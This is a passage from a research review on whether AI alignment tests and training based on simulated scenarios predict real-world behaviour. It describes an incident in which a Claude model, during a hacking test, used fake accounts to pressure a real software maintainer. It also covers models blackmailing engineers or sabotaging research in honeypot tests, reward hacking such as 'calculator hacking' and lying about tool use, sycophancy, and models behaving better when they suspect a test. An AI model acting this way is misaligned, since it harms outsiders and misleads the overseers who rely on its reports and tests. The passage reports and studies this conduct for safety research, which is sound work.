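Researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for sabotage of computer code in 80 ordinary Petri audits and 80 that used detailed, prewritten environments. The model clearly stated that it suspected a test in three of the ordinary audits and none of the detailed ones. Researchers found no clear case of sabotage in either set, so the experiment cannot show whether suspicion affects how often sabotage occurs.

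These experiments changed more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Critique refinement also made the simulated users subtler and their pressure more gradual, which may have made the Claude models more likely to give in whether or not they suspected a test. The researchers think the refinement also made some scenarios less harmful, which could explain the fall in GPT-5.5's score. A finding of no change in behavior is also hard to interpret, because a model might behave differently only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

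### Replays of a real incident

In July 2026 an incident during a UK AISI test let researchers study a model's beliefs more directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model access to the real internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

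In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who runs it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have attacked because it believed they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute tested this by replaying the run. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the results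 of its actions. In separate trials, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still prepared or continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained all 16 additions, so the researchers detected no effect from telling it who would be harmed. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it prepared or continued the attack in only 3 of 25 replays.

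The model's answers predicted its behaviour badly, much as people's answers to written dilemmas failed to predict what they did with the mice. Five other models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also frequently continued in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack in any replay. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

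Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was simulated, it cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that he or she was simulated.

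Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model tends towards conclusions that let it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded such conclusions, but they didn't have enough information about Mythos 5's training to check. If they are right, a model's stated belief that a situation is simulated may be partly a justification for misbehaviour rather than its cause, and a more realistic test would not necessarily prevent the misbehaviour.

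The replays were simulations, so Mythos 5 might have ignored the additions because it recognized that the situation was not real. The researchers doubt that this affected their main findings, although they left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis for this reason. The original attack took place on the real internet, so the same doubt does not apply. But both the attack and the replays involved hacking exercises, so they provide little evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary work.

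### Better behaviour or better detection?

Järviniemi and colleagues then used Petri to run eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
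| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because it usually recognised that the tool results were invented. But models sometimes say they are in a simulation during real use too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

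The low rates for newer Claude models are ambiguous for a different reason. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 considered this much more often, and they may have behaved well for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this or a real improvement in alignment explains the low rates. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

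A low attack rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as steps it could not carry out, so it might attack more often if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

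Anthropic found that biased reasoning like Mythos 5's had become less common in its newer models, and it presents some evidence that changes to its training environments caused the decline. It acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going out of bounds.

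## Does alignment trained on imagined scenarios reach situations it did not cover?

Developers rely on *generalisation* for situations that training leaves out, which means the model applies what it learned in other situations. Generalisation can extend to surprisingly different situations. For example, training Claude to advise people in chat almost eliminated its misbehaviour in tests where it acted on its own with tools. But researchers have measured most such successes in imagined scenarios, and evidence from real use is sparser and harder to interpret.

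### From chat to tools

The most detailed public account comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who investigated why Claude 4 blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee is about to shut the model down and is having an affair.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training meant to make the model harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third explanation is largely right, because almost all the safety material was chat without tools. They suggest that when Claude had tools, a goal and a threat, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might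 do.

Several results fit this explanation. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Better safety material and documents that changed only what the model expected of AIs in general both reduced misbehaviour. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning, but the runs described in detail used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they are weak evidence about whether training in other skills caused the problem. The remedies may also have worked without removing the original cause.

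In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the training situations directly. They started with chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, usually with no system prompt or a short one. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, and the model was still talking to a person. Even so, misbehaviour in honeypots fell faster during training when the mix included these altered tasks. The effect was small but statistically significant.

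We would expect this result from Brunswik's argument. If a model never has tools when it receives harmful requests in training, it may learn to be careful only when it has no tools. Varying the irrelevant details breaks that link. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the tools or the system prompts mattered more, because the researchers changed both.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, describes a model whose good behaviour in chat did not carry over to other tasks. The researchers trained the model on tasks where it could cheat to get a high score. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts then made it behave well in tests that resembled chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks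 where it used tools, so testing it only in chat would have missed the problem.

### Refusing the bait

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehaviour by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots like those in the test. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, which tested whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data could not have included it.

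| Extra training material | Size in tokens (words and parts of words) | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots in which the assistant does not take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

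The small effect of the first honeypot set is surprising, because all of its roughly 10,000 transcripts showed an assistant declining a temptation much like those in the test. In one transcript, an assistant that repaired fishing boats could have sabotaged a rival system. It spent most of its reply on the boats and the rival's safety record, and dismissed sabotage in two sentences.

For the next set, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while Claude was writing the replies, then removed them before training. The best instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. In one transcript, the assistant noted that altering performance data would be falsification, agreed that it was being judged by an unfair measure, and decided to object through proper channels.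 Training on such replies cut misbehaviour to about 3%, even though the assistant declined the bait in the previous set too.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the advice set, a user faces the ethical problem and Claude only gives advice. One user manages cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests letting the system act alone only where its actions are easy to reverse.

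Nobody in this conversation tempts the AI, and it has no tools. Yet the advice set, with one twenty-eighth as many tokens, worked about as well as the largest honeypot set. It also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots had not reduced misbehaviour on that audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it stops a problem from showing up on the test that revealed it without removing the problem elsewhere.

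Claude wrote the advice set in stages:

1. It derived principles from its constitution and invented a situation to test each one.
2. It drafted the system prompt and the user's message.
3. It reviewed the draft and rewrote it to be more natural and varied.
4. It replied, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
5. It reread the whole conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply.

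The researchers then left out individual stages to see which ones mattered. When they skipped rewriting the prompts, the rate of misbehaviour in honeypots was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's result. When they skipped rewriting the replies, it was 19%, not much better than the 22% before any extra training. Training on the situations therefore did little to reduce misbehaviour unless the replies were very good.

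OpenAI researchers reached a similar result by another method in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model write conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in fields from health to engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning material with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. It did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and significantly worse on three, than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked.

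The benefit also extended to a different subject. A model whose only special material was health conversations cheated less on impossible coding tasks. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best.

Both experiments show that the lesson a model draws from a situation can matter more than the situation, but not that realistic situations are unimportant. Kutasov and colleagues found they could skip the stage that was partly meant to make the users sound human. In their instructions to Claude, they complained that many user messages were long and well organised, gave too much context, or opened with the user's name. Synthetic questions for search systems and chatbots had similar faults. But honeypots are invented too, so they are a poor test of whether training on tidy messages leaves a model less prepared for untidy ones.

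### Documents and stories

Before training a model on conversations, developers can also try to change how it predicts AIs will behave. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that acted in line with Claude's constitution, then on ordinary chat. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in honeypots, even though they were not about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

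That 19% is not comparable with the 1% for the advice set, because it comes from one honeypot instead of three and from a different starting model. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The models, including the released Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so they had not fully adopted the character that the documents described.

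The documents can also determine which lesson a model takes from examples that fit more than one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. One model's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, while the other's explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both models then learned from identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

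Li and colleagues then trained models on documents about self-preservation and loyalty to goals, and fine-tuned them on single chat exchanges. They tested the models as email agents that discovered they might be replaced. With both stages, average misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. With fine-tuning alone, on replies that included written reasoning, it fell to 48% and 14%. But with much more of this fine-tuning, the second model nearly stopped misbehaving even without the documents, so documents may matter less in a large training run. Google DeepMind also combined documents with synthetic chat to give Gemini 3 Flash certain traits, and found that the chat stage instilled them robustly, including outside the training distribution.

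### When the effect fades

How well training on documents generalizes to new situations depends on the test and on later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AIs behaving well. The models then answered questions that offered one good and one bad action. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions with matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions without them.

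The second result shows that the models had not just memorised answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions. Guessing would also have produced bad choices half the time, so the untreated models may have had no clear tendency in either direction, which would make them easier to shift than a capable model with an established tendency.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested these documents on a larger model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than before. In most chat tests, the good and bad documents had about the same effect. In tests with tools, the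 three copies did not differ significantly on average.

One of the chat tests used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to make models deceive the user. In this test too, good documents gave no clear advantage over bad ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model. The experiment shows that success on questions close to the training material can disappear in more realistic tests. It covered only one type of document, so it does not contradict the results from documents about a constitution.

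In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of text that included documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the fair crew and the cheapest crew later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

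The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the right answer was the cheapest crew but the charter required another. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The reversal is understandable because both motives led to the same answer in the other 98% of examples, so only the 164 conflicting cases showed which motive the trainers would reward. A honeypot that always combines a threat, a motive and an opportunity is ambiguous in the same way. A few real tasks in which cutting a corner earned a higher score could resolve that ambiguity the wrong way, while a few well-chosen counterexamples might resolve it correctly.

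Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Compliance with the demonstrated rules was nearly perfect with or without the documents. The setting is simple and most results come from a single training run, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Companies may have better methods than those they publish.

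### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in the test fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, whose training drew on newer methods. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, so the honeypots alone would have made Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 look about equally safe.

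The comparison is consistent with the laboratory results, but it cannot isolate their cause. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, and Anthropic also changed other training data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards between the releases. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the training method, because they changed one set of material at a time in the same model.

### Imagined training, imagined tests

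Researchers call a test *out-of-distribution* if its situations differ from those in training, but such a test is not necessarily any closer to real use. Advice about a power grid and a story about blackmail differ in format, in who faces the dilemma and in whether the model has tools, yet both are invented scenarios built around a dilemma. In an ordinary coding session, a model may first have to notice that there is a dilemma.

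Most of these experiments therefore show transfer from one imagined distribution to another. Suppose a model learns to reason carefully about ethics only when a situation looks like an ethical test. Its scores would improve on blackmail stories, two-choice questions and automated audits, but its behaviour might hardly change in a long session where the temptation is one detail among hundreds. There is no proof that Claude learned this narrower lesson, but tests that all look like ethical tests cannot rule it out.

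In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly, became much rarer in test environments unlike those used in training. But the models also became more likely to reason that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model believes a situation is real.

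Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the most direct check on this worry. Sixteen of their 53 tests used data from real ChatGPT traffic, and their specially trained model beat the ordinary one on 14 of those. The average gain on the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 on all 53. If both averages give each test equal weight, the average gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points, roughly three times the gain on the real-traffic tests.

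Training on imagined scenarios also helped in real conversations, but less. However, the two groups of tests covered different kinds of behaviour, and a model that already does well in real conversations has less room to improve. Measuring how much of the benefit is lost in real conversations would require real and invented versions of the same kinds of situation. The 16 tests also may not have been representative of traffic.

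The specially trained model also refused more requests in representative everyday chats, 2.7% compared with 1.5% before. On the alignment tests its refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, but many of those tests involve requests that a model should refuse. Refusals do not explain most of the improvement, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused. A test containing only situations that tempt a model to misbehave would not measure how often a more cautious model refuses harmless requests.

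### Before and after in real traffic

A few developers have published data on how their models' behaviour changed with actual users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the August version, both in real traffic and on test sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. The table converts the test scores to rates of undesired replies so the reductions can be compared.

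| Subject | Undesired replies in tests, before and after | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar crises | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Behaviour improved in real use on all three subjects, but on two of them it improved less than in the tests. OpenAI had picked the test cases for their difficulty, which could exaggerate an improvement. The figures from real use are also uncertain, because such conversations are very rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

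The figures do not isolate the effect of training, because OpenAI also gave users more access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the improvement on self-harm to both the new model and additional safeguards. Clinicians wrote ideal replies, but OpenAI does not say how many of the training situations were imagined and how many came from users.

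The comparison for sycophancy is somewhat cleaner. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic, while the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. That is a reduction of 64%. In early A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the fixed test slightly understated the improvement. But the two models differed in many ways, so these results are better evidence for the test than for any particular training method.

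### Imagined scenarios based on real failures

Developers can also use real conversations to decide which scenarios to invent. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations at random and found that roughly 6% asked for personal guidance. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships.

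They then looked for the cause. Users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other subjects. Across the guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. The researchers identified how people pushed back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around these patterns. During training, Claude gave two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded the replies against the constitution.

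Anthropic tested the result by having new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and sycophancy also fell on other subjects. These results do not estimate how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use, because users had shared the conversations through a feedback button and the researchers had picked ones where earlier models failed. Anthropic also does not say how much the new scenarios contributed, since much else changed between the models.

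This approach resembles Hammond's proposal to build artificial cases with the structure of real ones. The scenarios were still imagined, but evidence from users determined which pressures they included. This has an advantage over asking a model to invent difficult conversations, because a simulated user who is always polite would seldom push back.

### Training on the conversations themselves

Some researchers train on recorded conversations instead of imagined scenarios. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used conversations derived from WildChat. One method rewrites unsatisfactory replies using the user's follow-up message. The other uses a reward model to score replies based on information from the user's earlier conversations. Both methods outperformed strong alternatives at personalising replies and following instructions.

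*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that training on 14,000 user interactions from WildChat improved results on general tests of chat quality and following instructions. Training on 14,000 whole conversations (about 50,000 interactions), drawn at random and unfiltered, also helped, but it slightly reduced ability in mathematics and coding.

Neither set of results shows whether such training makes a model less likely to deceive users or misuse tools. The studies also don't compare real and imagined situations paired with equally good replies, so they can't show whether the source of the situations matters. Training on people's reactions in real conversations could strengthen the sycophancy that Anthropic found when people pushed back, if the model learns to say whatever calms an annoyed user.

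## How well do replayed conversations predict behaviour after release?

Recorded conversations are useful for testing as well as training. In deployment simulation, an unreleased model writes the next reply in real conversations. OpenAI uses these replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast. In the main published test, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. The method was good at predicting which faults would become much more or less common. But its forecast rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, and it underestimated the rate of one fault by a factor of 21.

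### From old conversations to a forecast

Three OpenAI researchers, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll, published a forerunner of the method in December 2025. The larger study by Williams and colleagues follows these steps:

1. Draw user messages from recent conversations with the old model, giving each message the same chance.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
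3. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
5. Freeze the instructions for the LLM judge that looks for each kind, then count. The resulting rates are the forecast.
6. After release, run the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compare.

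The replay method has a new model answer prefixes of conversations that people had with an old model, and uses the rate of some fault in those answers to estimate the rate when people use the new model. This assumes that people will bring the new model the same kinds of conversation that they brought the old one, and that the new model behaves in a replay as it would in the product.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all with the versions that reason before answering. They left out OpenAI's employees and all use of Codex, its coding agent, in addition to the exclusions already described (users who had opted out, business accounts, temporary chats, the programming interface and file attachments). The forecasts therefore don't cover a lawyer who uploads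 a contract or a programmer who lets an agent edit files. The check after release uses the same filtered traffic, so it can't measure how differently the model behaves in the excluded traffic.

The judges looked for 20 faults. Eleven concern content or replies that OpenAI does not allow, such as hate, sexual content and reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or promising to keep working in the background.

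### Predicting the direction of change

Before a launch, a developer first wants to know whether each fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three model changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

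| Correct predictions of direction | Deployment simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Real rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All comparisons | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

When the researchers included faults that the hard prompts don't cover, simulation got 84% of the large changes right.

The gap between 12 and 7 is partly due to extremist content. None of the models failed any of the hard prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change at any of the three releases, and the researchers counted all three predictions as misses. Simulation was right all three times, but on little evidence. Its rates for extremism ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000 replies, or between one and four replies in a sample of about 200,000. Excluding extremism, simulation was right on 9 of the 10 large changes and the hard prompts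 on 7. The two remaining disagreements were both about help with violent crime.

A developer also can't know before release which faults will change by 1.5 times. The figure of 12 out of 13 describes comparisons the researchers picked afterwards, and the rate over all comparisons was 74%.

### Predicting the rate

Simulation can also forecast how common a fault will be, which hard prompts cannot do directly. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 replies.

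| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting fabricated facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

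Across 60 forecasts (20 faults at three releases), forecast and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the fault is rare or common. As with the .99 correlation for Brunswik's student, this figure is high partly because the values cover a very wide range. GPT-5.4's most common fault was almost 150 times as frequent as its rarest. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about .88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about .87.

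OpenAI reports that its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming the rates would not change also gives a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

The researchers had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of no change. To test it, they scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If K of N real replies have the fault and the forecast probability is p, the score is

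−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better, and the heaviest penalty is for calling a fault very rare when it is fairly common. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the result does not support the hypothesis.

Three faults largely determined the overall result. Simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but its error on fabricated facts offset that gain, because it forecast a large fall and the rate rose. Calculator hacking therefore decided the result.

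Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. Simulation was more accurate than that forecast for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. The eight wins are weaker evidence than they look, because a forecast of no change does worst on the faults that changed most. They still show that simulation can detect real changes, whereas always assuming no change would give a developer no warning of a bad release.

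### Why the win over hard prompts is not confirmed

The researchers had also registered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast rates better than the hard prompts. To turn a score on the hard prompts into a rate, they fitted a line for each kind of content, using only the three earlier models:

log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β.

A line with two unknowns fitted to three points can predict very inaccurately. For non-violent crime, it predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, when the actual rate was 11.4 and the simulation's forecast was 12.0. Such errors may come as much from the fitting as from the prompts, which OpenAI chose for their difficulty rather than for estimating rates.

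The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. While analysing the results, they found two mistakes that had made simulation look better. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and a programming error had weakened the estimates from the hard prompts.

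| Forecasts | Better than no change | Better than hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-value of 0.047 comes from trying all 512 combinations of keeping or reversing the signs of the nine score differences. Simulation's average lead was at least as large as the observed one in 24 of the 512, which is just under the usual 5% threshold. The researchers caution against treating the result as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

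The 20 April forecasts still count as genuine predictions, because they were made before anyone had seen the outcomes. But a developer deciding in early March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set of forecasts, which did not significantly beat either alternative.

### Calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. A user may wrongly believe that the answer came from an outside source. OpenAI treats this as a form of reward hacking. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

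The researchers ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and it found the fault. They conclude that the audit would have caught it before the real release, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common fault. No new kind of fault turned up in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the audit had nothing new to find in that release.

OpenAI forecast that the same fault would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's actual rate had been 11.0, so OpenAI had forecast a steep fall when the rate in fact more than tripled.

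Chance can't explain an error this large. In 200,000 replayed replies, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, while a rate of 1.7 would produce three or four. The fault wasn't unforeseen either, because the researchers already knew about it and had a judge checking for it. They concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Where the errors came from

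A forecast can fail because people bring the new model different conversations, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after its release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

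The first ratio on the right compares different prefixes under the same model and replay conditions, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference must come from the replay. The two errors can cancel. If old prefixes doubled the rate of a fault and an unfaithful replay halved it, the forecast would be right despite both errors.

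The largest errors came mainly from the replay. If the replay had been perfectly faithful, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the replay alone must therefore account for an error of at least a factor of eight (21 / 2.5).

The researchers suspect the main reason was that they did not generate the replies with the same software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. Tools were also a problem, because calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser. The rate may have changed when the browser behaved differently, but the study did not test this separately.

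Using old prefixes hurt the predictions less, probably because successive GPT-5 models were released within a few months of each other to much the same users. The researchers sampled prefixes from long periods, and now think the most recent weeks might have been a better choice. The rate of the typical fault varied more during one model's release than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. Changes that OpenAI made to the system prompt during a release may explain part of the variation.

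They warn that old prefixes may not work as well after a large jump in a model's abilities. When a coding agent goes from fixing one function to working alone overnight, people will give it different jobs, few of which will appear in last month's sessions.

### Simulating an agent's tools

In an ordinary chat, the prefix contains most of what the model saw. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and the results depend on files, servers and websites that have since changed. Rebuilding all of them is often impractical. If developers instead gave an unreleased model access to the live systems, it could leak data or delete files while being tested for that behaviour.

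Williams and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-5.4, make up the results of the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 write the final turn of each. The simulator could draw on four kinds of information:

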